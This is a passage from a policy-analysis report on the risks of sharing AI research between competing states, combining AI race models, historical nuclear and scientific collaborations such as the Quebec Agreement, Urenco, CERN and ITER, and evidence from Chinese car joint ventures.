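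Suppose that a firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational enough to stop at all. With faster detection, the firm is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the rival has stopped, and so to free-ride on the rival's restraint. If both firms wait, neither stops. Detection has to be faster still before a firm can safely stop first and expect its rival to follow. An inspection system that reveals restraint after some months could therefore be worse at getting firms to stop than a slower one.

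*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that verification slows the race while the technology is under development but destabilizes the final "breakout" stage. That stage resembles the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when a state that cheats has no future cooperation to lose.

### What partners learn about one another's progress

Joint research also shows each state how close the other is to winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked whether such information makes a race more dangerous. Each team in their model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing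 one.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the two teams. Losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and a team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0. The table applies the equations of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams when μ is 1.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
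|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 52% | 30% |

The race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, a team that knows it is weak takes large risks. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which a small cut in safety could decide who wins. In the table, the danger is slightly higher with public capabilities than with private ones when enmity between the teams is high, and slightly lower when enmity is milder.

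Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. The table shows how much lower enmity would help, but the model takes the level of enmity as given and doesn't show how sharing would change it. Merging also reduces the number of competitors. With enmity at 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster is 63% with three teams and 52% with two.

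In this model the better-performing team always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption by adding a measure of "decisiveness", m. If two states' performance levels are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where e is here the base of natural logarithms. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20. A low m describes research in which luck matters a great deal. A high m describes research in which the remaining steps are clear and the better-prepared team will almost certainly complete them first.

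States that learn one another's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. Joint research might therefore make a race safer in its early, uncertain years and more dangerous near the end.

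Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The model fits this story, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the argument, so the cases don't test it.

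Their model also contains a free-rider problem in safety. In the main version, only the winner can cause a disaster. In a variant where the loser's carelessness can also contribute, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and takes less care. States that have agreed to share findings could still each rely on the other to be careful.

### When it is safer for a laggard to catch up

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found conditions in which a leader can make a race less dangerous by helping a laggard. States in their model gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the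 risk of a disaster, which would hurt the winner and the loser alike.

If the laggard hates losing and its inferior technology has a decent chance of winning, it will gamble on deploying that technology before learning to make it safe. Sharing technology with it lets it catch up and deploy something equally powerful with more understanding and less risk, which makes a shared disaster less likely. But if the laggard minds losing less, or its technology is too poor to win, it will take risks only after catching up, so sharing makes disaster more likely.

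The main result depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the laggard's technology, so both have to be high. The rival a leader is least willing to help may therefore be the one whose progress would most reduce the danger. However, the model doesn't include a decision to share. The laggard catches up by chance, and the only disadvantage to the leader is that it becomes less likely to win. Stafford and colleagues also warn against using the result as a general reason to narrow gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

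Sharing safety research can backfire too. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and deploying the most powerful available version carries a fixed chance of disaster on each attempt. When that chance is above about 20%, the states can settle on a cautious course in which neither deploys while one is still behind. When it is below about 17%, both always deploy their most powerful version. An improvement from 21% to 16% would therefore make each attempt safer but the whole race more dangerous. Large enough improvements do reduce the danger, and smaller ones are enough between bitter enemies, who are already willing to take the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until these have advanced far enough.

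### Is a race worth winning too dangerous to run?

Several writers argue that states would not rationally race for the most powerful AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, built a deliberately neutral model to compare this view with its opposite. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Two identical countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of being first.

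A country that accelerates while the other keeps to the normal pace gains an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is smaller, each country prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the extra gain is 16. If c is 10, a country gets 60 when both keep to the normal pace and 66 when it alone accelerates, so it accelerates. If c is 20, accelerating alone brings only 56, so both countries can keep to the normal pace. But even if c is 1,000, each country will accelerate if it expects the other to, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that keeps to the normal pace alone would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

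Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in every round whether to accelerate or keep to the normal pace, until someone develops AGI. Restraint becomes easier if AGI is probably far off and the normal pace benefits them more in the meantime, as long as each country can detect when the other accelerates. The model assumes identical countries, so it can't be used to test whether a leader and a laggard would behave differently. It also doesn't include research sharing.

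*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, will gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival about to lose the race might attack data centres to stop the United States from winning. The United States could avoid that risk only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might win. In the first case it would have no reason to race, hiding such a large project would be very difficult, and in the last case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

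A decisive advantage would probably also require AI to improve extremely fast, which would make it harder to control. Whoever controlled it could overpower domestic opponents as well as foreign ones. Katzke and Futerman also see a dilemma in preventing leakage. If rivals can steal the research, they keep pace, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

In one model, the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. For example, suppose each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

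This result, which makes restraint look easy, depends heavily on the value assigned to being the only state to race. If that value were 9, a state would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back before restraint made sense. Above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and even complete trust in its rival would not make restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman give reasons for a low value, but they don't calculate it from the dangers they describe. They also assume that states seek mainly to survive, whereas a government that wanted to dominate others would value winning more.

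They give a counterexample in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers both outcomes equally bad. The United States would then build one despite the danger. An agreement would change this decision if it reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, which is why the argument relies so much on verification.

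Great enough danger might still stop a race, even between states with little trust in each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and win safely, so pausing does some good even if the other state races. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each may therefore pause whatever the other does, which can't happen in the RAND model.

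Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. To estimate roughly how bad a catastrophe would have to be to deter them, suppose that a safe victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and two equal states that both pause have an even chance of winning. If racing against a paused rival guaranteed victory, a state would keep to the pause only if a catastrophe were more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe victory is good. When one state is clearly ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it, so the leader's willingness to be careful is no evidence that its rival will be careful too.

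Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, and think it might apply to the United States and China. Racing makes the firms' profits grow faster, but disaster becomes possible when AI capabilities run ahead of safety. Two firms that are level in the race do better by keeping pace with safety if the yearly chance of disaster from racing is greater than the yearly profit growth they give up by slowing down. If profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and 4% at the slower pace, that chance has to exceed about 6%. The firms race when the risk is low and may do either when it is intermediate. When it is high, only the slower pace is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds.

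The danger of a race can therefore be a good reason for restraint, but it is a weaker reason for sharing research with a rival. Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as no better than losing control of AI. In the opening calculation, that means setting L equal to D. With a prize of 100, the leader then keeps its research to itself, because sharing improves the rival's chance of winning. A restraint agreement would hold both states back, but sharing can do so only if the rival stops racing in return, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain.

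## Historical cases of shared strategic technology

Stafford and Trager based their bargain on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but states have shared strategic technology on several other terms. The table compares six cases by who led, what the partners shared, what leaked, who contributed too little and how the rules dealt with these problems.

| Case | Who led | What partners shared | What leaked | Who underpaid | How the rules dealt with it |
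|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British-American atomic bomb work | Britain until about 1942, then the United States | Scientists, bomb research, uranium ore | Bomb designs, to the Soviet Union | Britain, by American reckoning | Limits on exchange; American control over British commercial gains |
| Civil nuclear aid | The United States and the Soviet Union | Reactors, fuel, training | Plutonium for India's 1974 test | Recipients owed restraint, not research | Inspections; a right to recall equipment |
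| Urenco (uranium enrichment) | No single state | Centrifuge technology | Centrifuge designs, to Pakistan | No major dispute | Sales of sealed machines to later customers |
| CERN (particle physics) | No single state | Accelerators, published results | Little to leak | Outsiders use the results for free | Dues in proportion to national income |
| ITER (nuclear fusion) | No single state | Components, intellectual property | No known major leak | Members that paid or delivered late | No withdrawal in the first ten years |
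| Intelsat (communications satellites) | The United States | Satellites, ground-station methods | No known major leak | No major dispute | Ownership in proportion to use |

### How Britain lost its lead in atomic research

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and might be ready in as little as two years. Britain passed its findings to the United States, which was behind and had little to give in return. That October, President Franklin Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Prime Minister Winston Churchill did not answer until December, and the programmes stayed separate. The British doubted American security, but a Soviet agent in Britain, John Cairncross, had already given Moscow a copy of the MAUD report.

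The United States then entered the war and overtook Britain within months. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that its pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger.

By then the Americans were less interested. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work" and should share no more than it had to. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a letter of December 1942 in which James Conant, a senior science administrator, argued for shutting the British out of most of the work. Conant thought allies should share military secrets only to help win the current war, and telling Britain how to produce the material for a bomb would not help because Britain wasn't producing any. He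 expected that Canada might withhold heavy water and uranium ore in response, but thought the United States could probably cope.

Stimson complained about free-riding, while Conant complained mostly about leakage. Conant and his colleague Vannevar Bush also suspected that Britain wanted the research for commerce and prestige after the war, which would be a form of leakage because the owner had not agreed to that use. Conant wrote that it would be hard to share research while withholding development, because the line between them was "nebulous" and the same people often did both. A joint AI laboratory that tried to share basic findings but not engineering methods would face the same difficulty.

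Roosevelt approved the restrictions. The Americans stopped sharing information on plutonium, heavy water production and bomb design. Britain stopped sending scientists, and the Americans then cut off all exchange. Churchill (1943) complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)* that the American War Department was asking for British results "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

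British officials estimated that building a bomb alone would take about 20,000 workers, 500,000 tons of steel and probably too much time to affect the war in Europe, so they decided to try the Americans again. Bush and Conant, meanwhile, had concluded that James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and one or two other British scientists would be useful enough to justify revealing weapon designs to them. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Churchill also told Bush that Germany or Russia might get the weapon first unless Americans and Britons worked together. The advantage of being first was therefore a reason to share with an ally, even though it makes a leader reluctant to share with its rival.

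### The Quebec Agreement and the spies

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* in August 1943. They promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the work programme and allocate scarce materials.

The agreement dealt with free-riding by letting the American president decide what industrial or commercial benefits Britain could have after the war, since the United States was bearing most of the cost of production. To limit leakage, it allowed scientists working on the same part of the project to exchange information fully but required special arrangements for exchange about large production plants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, used that requirement to keep the British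 almost entirely out of Hanford, the plutonium production site. Wellerstein notes that they still learned a good deal about plutonium through their work at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory.

Whether Britain contributed its share depends on how one values ideas against factories. The United States paid for nearly all the plants. But Britain had done much to persuade the Americans that a bomb was possible, it gave up its own wartime project, and four members of its mission became group leaders at Los Alamos. Wellerstein thinks Conant was wrong to believe the British had little to contribute.

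Conant was right about secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission, gave the Soviet Union technical information on the bomb's design. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service MI5, this and information from other sources helped the Soviets progress rapidly on what was effectively a copy of the American bomb. MI5 investigated him again after the war, when he worked at the British research establishment at Harwell, and found nothing incriminating. He kept spying until 1949, when decoded Soviet messages exposed him.

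This leak is weaker evidence against sharing than it first appears. It went to the Soviet Union, which both partners wanted to exclude, and Fuchs had begun passing British research to Soviet intelligence before he went to America. Shutting Britain out would have kept him away from Los Alamos, but the Soviets also had American sources there, including the physicist Theodore Hall. A joint project adds risk because more people know the secrets and each partner depends on the other's vetting, but it adds less if many spies have already infiltrated the leading country's program.

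The British government itself is known to have breached the agreement once. In 1944 the Americans learned that Britain had secretly promised France nuclear information in return for the use of French patents. The United States and Canada objected that this violated the ban on telling third parties, and Britain broke its promise to the French. The rules restrained a government that wanted to keep its partner, but they didn't stop an individual who didn't care about the partnership.

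### Why the United States cut Britain off

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on "full collaboration" in atomic research after the war, for military and commercial purposes, unless both decided to end it. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, titled after the British code name for the project, also called for steps to ensure that the physicist Niels Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. After Roosevelt died the following April, American officials could not find their copy, which had been misfiled among naval papers.

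President Harry Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by the State Department official Arneson, describes how they soon disagreed about what it meant. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was therefore entitled to help with the programme it was now starting. Truman replied that he had promised to share basic science and had never understood the words to cover the design of a plutonium plant.

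In Arneson's account, American officials had reasons for refusing that had little to do with British honesty. They worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They also feared that a new agreement, which they would have to register with the United Nations, would upset negotiations there on international control of atomic energy.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act, forbade the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on secret data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. As Congress debated the bill, police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union while working in Montreal. Most members of Congress also knew nothing of the wartime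 promises to Britain. Later international agreements would override the Act if Congress approved them, but the wartime agreements predated it and lacked that approval, so British scientists lost access even to papers they had written themselves.

Britain built the bomb despite the cut-off. A small group of ministers decided to build one in January 1947, partly because the Americans had stopped sharing, and Britain tested it in October 1952. The United States could withhold its documents, but scientists who had worked at Los Alamos brought back expertise that was crucial to the project. Their knowledge had gaps, for example in plutonium metallurgy.

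Britain also had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under an arrangement of July 1946, the two countries divided new ore equally, so Britain built up stocks it could not yet use while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the United States reopened talks, mainly to get more ore. Under the resulting agreement of January 1948, Arneson reports, the United States received most of the ore and the two governments resumed exchanging information in nine areas. Britain wanted a wider exchange, but American law prevented it.

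Later that year Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that Britain was making plutonium for weapons. Bush replied in *British Plutonium Production* that he did not think Britain had broken the arrangements. Strauss's warning fits Grieco's account of relative gains, since Britain's progress worried him even though Britain seems to have kept its word.

In 1949 the United States offered Britain, a close ally, the benefits of a technology in place of the research behind it. The Americans would make atomic bombs available if Britain curtailed its own programme. Britain would have had weapons before its own target date, but it refused because relying on others for such important weapons was not "compatible with our status as a first-class power". The British suggested a smaller reduction in their programme, but American opposition and Fuchs's arrest in February 1950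 ended the talks.

### Why the United States resumed sharing in 1958

Fuchs's arrest also suspended talks between the United States, Britain and Canada on atomic cooperation. But the UK Government's *What's the Context* (2020), written by Foreign Office historians, concludes that the case did not fundamentally change that cooperation, which American reluctance to share had already strained. A government may therefore use a leak as an excuse when it has other reasons for refusing to share. Documents in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* show that for several years American policy was to withhold weapon designs from every foreign government but allow the sharing of some information on how to use the weapons.

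The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 and Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test that November changed this. Congress amended the law in July 1958 to let the president share weapon design information, but only with a country that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The United States and Britain signed their Mutual Defense Agreement the next day.

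The condition limited leakage by ruling out the partners that would learn the most. It also fits the model of Camacho and colleagues, in which a leader is more willing to share with a laggard that is close behind. But Sputnik had made allies more valuable at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which factor mattered more.

The agreement has lasted: the two governments have amended it ten times, and in 2024 they removed its last expiry date. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a small amount of tritium. The US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls the agreement the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has with any country. Britain has come to depend on American missiles and technology, which gives it good reason to protect American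 secrets.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" at the United Nations in December 1953. According to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*, he believed the United States could share some nuclear materials and technical information with friendly nations for peaceful use, and he signed a new law in 1954. The United States then exported research reactors, trained foreign scientists and declassified a large amount of reactor data. The Soviet Union announced its own programme for China and several Eastern European countries in January 1955.

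The United States and the Soviet Union both began sharing nuclear technology with other countries despite their fear of each other. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, 2019) argues that each superpower led a group of weaker states and wanted to keep its followers and attract new ones, so once one offered nuclear technology, the other had to compete. On this account, rivalry between two leaders can increase sharing with third countries even while it prevents sharing between the leaders. An AI leader might likewise offer models or computing power to countries that would otherwise turn to its rival.

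A country that receives strategic technology can become a rival. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to help China build nuclear weapons, but refused in 1959 to hand over a sample bomb, and withdrew its experts in 1960 as relations worsened. It could not take back the training and plans it had already provided, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

The superpowers later worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, members promise to facilitate the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Many non-nuclear members complain that the nuclear powers have done less about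 disarmament than they promised.

The treaty also has a weakness on leakage, because a member can build up its civil nuclear industry with foreign help and then leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### India's test and Khan's theft

India never joined the treaty. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor, both on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not inspect the reactor. India separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in a test explosion in May 1974, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India could claim it had kept its promise because nobody had defined "peaceful" precisely enough to rule the explosion out.

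Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate controls on what they sold. *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the United States Code that covers atomic energy, now requires most American civil nuclear agreements to let the United States demand the return of material and equipment if the recipient detonates a nuclear device or ends its agreement on IAEA inspections. This right does not apply to agreements with nuclear-weapon states, and it could not recover the knowledge that engineers gained from running a reactor.

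Pakistan obtained its enrichment technology through theft from a joint project. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor from 1972 and translated German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

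No member of Urenco had cheated the others. Khan worked for a company several steps removed from the three governments, and he took the technology to a country outside the partnership. A joint AI project that relied on contractors in several countries would be exposed to the same kind of leak. Urenco's later enrichment plant in the United States suggests one remedy. It operates its centrifuges as a "black box", so the customer gets enriched uranium without learning how the machines work. Access to an AI model through an API is similar, but a customer can use the model's answers to copy it through distillation, while enriched uranium is no help in copying a centrifuge.

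### Did civil aid spread nuclear weapons?

India's test shows that civil aid can contribute to a weapon, but it is harder to tell whether such aid usually makes weapons more likely. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. It found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Civil aid gives a country trained staff and facilities, which make a bomb cheaper to build and leaders more confident that they could build one.

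A government already thinking about a bomb might seek civil nuclear help for that reason, in which case the agreement would come before the weapons programme without causing it. Fuhrmann tried to account for this in his analysis, but researchers can't observe a government's private intentions.

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that "sensitive" nuclear assistance, such as help with enriching uranium, separating plutonium or designing weapons, made proliferation more likely. If he is right, states can share ordinary reactor technology with much less danger. An AI project would need a similar distinction, but drawing one is harder when the same training method can improve both medical and military models.

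Miller disputed the link between nuclear power and proliferation in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He did not find that countries with nuclear energy programmes were significantly more likely overall to acquire weapons. He argued that these countries gain technical capability, but that other states also watch them more closely and can threaten to cut off their fuel and equipment. His finding does not directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted energy programmes. However, Fuhrmann's result is a reason to share less, while Miller's is a reason to share in ways that keep the recipient dependent.

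### CERN, ITER and Intelsat

CERN avoids the leakage problem by having very few secrets. Its 1953 founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Knowing the mass of a new particle gives no state an obvious advantage, so members have little reason to worry that others will gain more than they do.

Countries outside CERN can use its published results for free. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which a researcher there had invented, and countries that had never paid anything benefited enormously. Members still have reasons to pay. They vote on what to build, their companies compete for contracts, and their physicists work on the machines. They contribute in proportion to national income, and a member that falls far enough behind on its payments loses its vote. Spain left in 1969, largely because of the cost, but rejoined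 in 1983. A "CERN for AI" could copy the rules on dues, but AI research is much closer to practical use than particle physics is.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is closer to application, since its members hope that fusion will one day produce electricity. The members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe bears five elevenths of the construction cost and each of the others bears one eleventh, but all have access to the intellectual property that the project generates. Shared access could reward free-riders, but members supply most of their contributions in kind, so the others can easily see when one doesn't deliver. South Korea, for example, makes some sections of the reactor vessel and Europe makes others. Each member also develops its own industry as it builds its share, which reduces the temptation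 to hold back.

This arrangement has delayed the project, because components from different countries have to fit together and a late or faulty part holds up everyone. The members originally expected to start the reactor in 2016. In 2022 engineers were dealing with vessel sections whose edges did not match closely enough to weld as planned, and the 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034. Poor management and difficult engineering are also to blame, so contributions in kind explain only part of the delay.

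Some members have been unreliable about money too. The United States left ITER in 1999 and returned in 2003, after others had continued the design. In 2008 Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested. The treaty bars members from withdrawing in the first ten years, but it can't force national parliaments to approve funding on time.

Intelsat ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States was several years ahead of its partners, mostly allies, when they founded the organisation together in 1964. An American company, Comsat, managed the system, provided most of the initial capital and held about 60% of the votes. Major decisions also required some support from other members. European governments resented the arrangement, which they thought generated business for American aerospace firms. Negotiations ended in a permanent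 agreement that reduced Comsat's share to about 40% and phased out its management.

The permanent agreement tied each member's ownership to how much it used the satellites. A country that made more calls had to invest more and received a larger share of the revenue. This addressed free-riding because the members could measure use and bill for it. It would work less well for research, because a country may gain more from reading one good idea than from making a thousand routine requests.

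Intelsat dealt with leakage by sharing ground station technology but not launch technology. American and British engineers taught other countries in great detail how to build and run the ground stations that send and receive satellite signals. By 1979, stations in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania were using the network. Launch technology was more sensitive because a rocket that puts a satellite into orbit resembles one that carries a nuclear warhead. All of Intelsat's launches from 1965 to 1983 took place in Florida, and the United States restricted exports of key launch equipment.

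The policy limited leakage but did not prevent independent development. France did not want to depend on American rockets, so it helped build a European launcher. Britain had likewise built its own bomb after 1946. Both excluded partners were rich and technically capable. Poorer members of Intelsat had less reason to duplicate an expensive system they could already use.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

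The United States has also tried to share technology that makes a rival's weapons safer, whereas the earlier cases concern technology that makes the recipient stronger. In the early 1960s, it began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. An American defence official described the idea publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. The United States also offered the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks.

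A lock on a Soviet warhead protected Americans from a rogue Soviet officer, so the leader benefited when its rival's locks improved. The Soviet Union did not have to put much trust in the offer, because it could take the idea and build its own version. A basic design also revealed little about the warhead inside. More detailed help would have been riskier for both sides, because an engineer who knows exactly how a lock connects to a weapon may learn how the weapon works or how to disable it. After 2001 the United States considered offering such locks to Pakistan, but American lawyers objected and Pakistani officials feared a hidden means of switching off their weapons.

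Even a lock on a weapon can add some capability, because a government confident that nobody can fire its weapons without permission may be willing to spread them more widely or keep them readier for use. Some AI safety research can also add capability. The closest parallel to the lock's basic design may be a general description of how to prevent a failure, which each state then applies to its own systems in private.

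A later exchange with China ended over suspected leakage. From 1994 American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. They built a demonstration facility in Beijing, with American cameras, encrypted locks and a barcode system. Both governments approved topics in advance, and the Americans checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and restricted where they could go. The programme's funding was equivalent to about two full-time staff. In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox alleged that such exchanges had enabled widespread Chinese espionage, and the programme ended. Later critics discredited many of the committee's central claims. Even effective precautions against leakage may therefore not be enough to keep an exchange going if hostile politicians doubt them.

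### How far the cases apply to AI

Six cases are too few to separate one cause from another. CERN has had little trouble with leakage, but its research is far from application, it publishes everything, and it began among friendly European states. Any of these might explain the result. The cases also influenced one another. The United States led in three of them, and it designed Atoms for Peace after losing secrets to Fuchs.

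These cases are a biased sample because historians write about atomic bombs and giant laboratories, while ordinary research agreements that went well attract little attention. Projects that governments considered and dropped leave even less of a record. Leaks may also stay hidden for years, as Fuchs's did for about eight, so the absence of a known leak at Intelsat or ITER is only modest evidence that none occurred.

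The largest difference between these cases and AI is how much physical equipment and material a country needs beyond the information itself. India needed a reactor, heavy water and a plant to separate plutonium. Even after Khan had taken the designs, Pakistan needed years of work and parts from suppliers around the world. Inspectors can look for this equipment and material, and exporters can refuse to sell it. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model can run it as soon as they have enough suitable chips, and can give copies to others at almost no cost.

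Chips are much more like nuclear equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The paper acknowledges that the comparison would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large concentrations of chips.

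Training methods fall between the two. Like Khan's centrifuge designs, they are worth little to a state without the engineers and machines to apply them, but the states an AI leader would most want as partners already have both.

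## Statistical studies, surveys and simulation games

Measuring how much partners usually learn from one another requires larger samples than a handful of famous projects. The best data come from China, where for decades the government let foreign companies into many industries only if they formed a joint venture with a Chinese firm. Economists call this exchange of technology for market access "quid pro quo". The foreign company agreed to supply the joint venture with technology, but not necessarily to let its Chinese partner use the same knowledge in the partner's own products. When the partner did so, this was close to what governments mean by leakage.

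### What Chinese carmakers learned from their partners

China's first joint ventures in the car industry transferred little technology. Foreign carmakers used them in the 1980s to avoid a tariff of around 250%, and mostly shipped in kits of parts for assembly. In 1994 the Chinese government banned the kits, required the ventures to set up research centres and capped foreign ownership at 50%.

Chinese carmakers improved quickly, with or without a foreign partner. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) reports that malfunction rates in Chinese-brand cars fell by more than 75% between 2001 and 2014. These cars had 65% more malfunctions than joint-venture cars in 2001 and 33% more in 2014. Competition, better suppliers and ordinary experience could all have contributed, so the improvement alone does not show that any carmaker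 learned from a foreign partner.

To isolate that learning, Bai and colleagues looked at what each car was unusually good at. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's with First Auto Works makes fuel-efficient ones. If Brilliance learned from BMW, its own cars should have better engines than their overall quality would suggest. The researchers used owner surveys covering 19 aspects of quality. They subtracted each model's overall quality and the general trend for its type of car, then compared 13,946 pairs of Chinese and joint-venture models, 723 of which came from partners.

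Chinese firms tended to share the strengths of their joint ventures. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on an aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models of the same type scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models did. That is about a sixth of the resemblance between two models made by the same joint venture.

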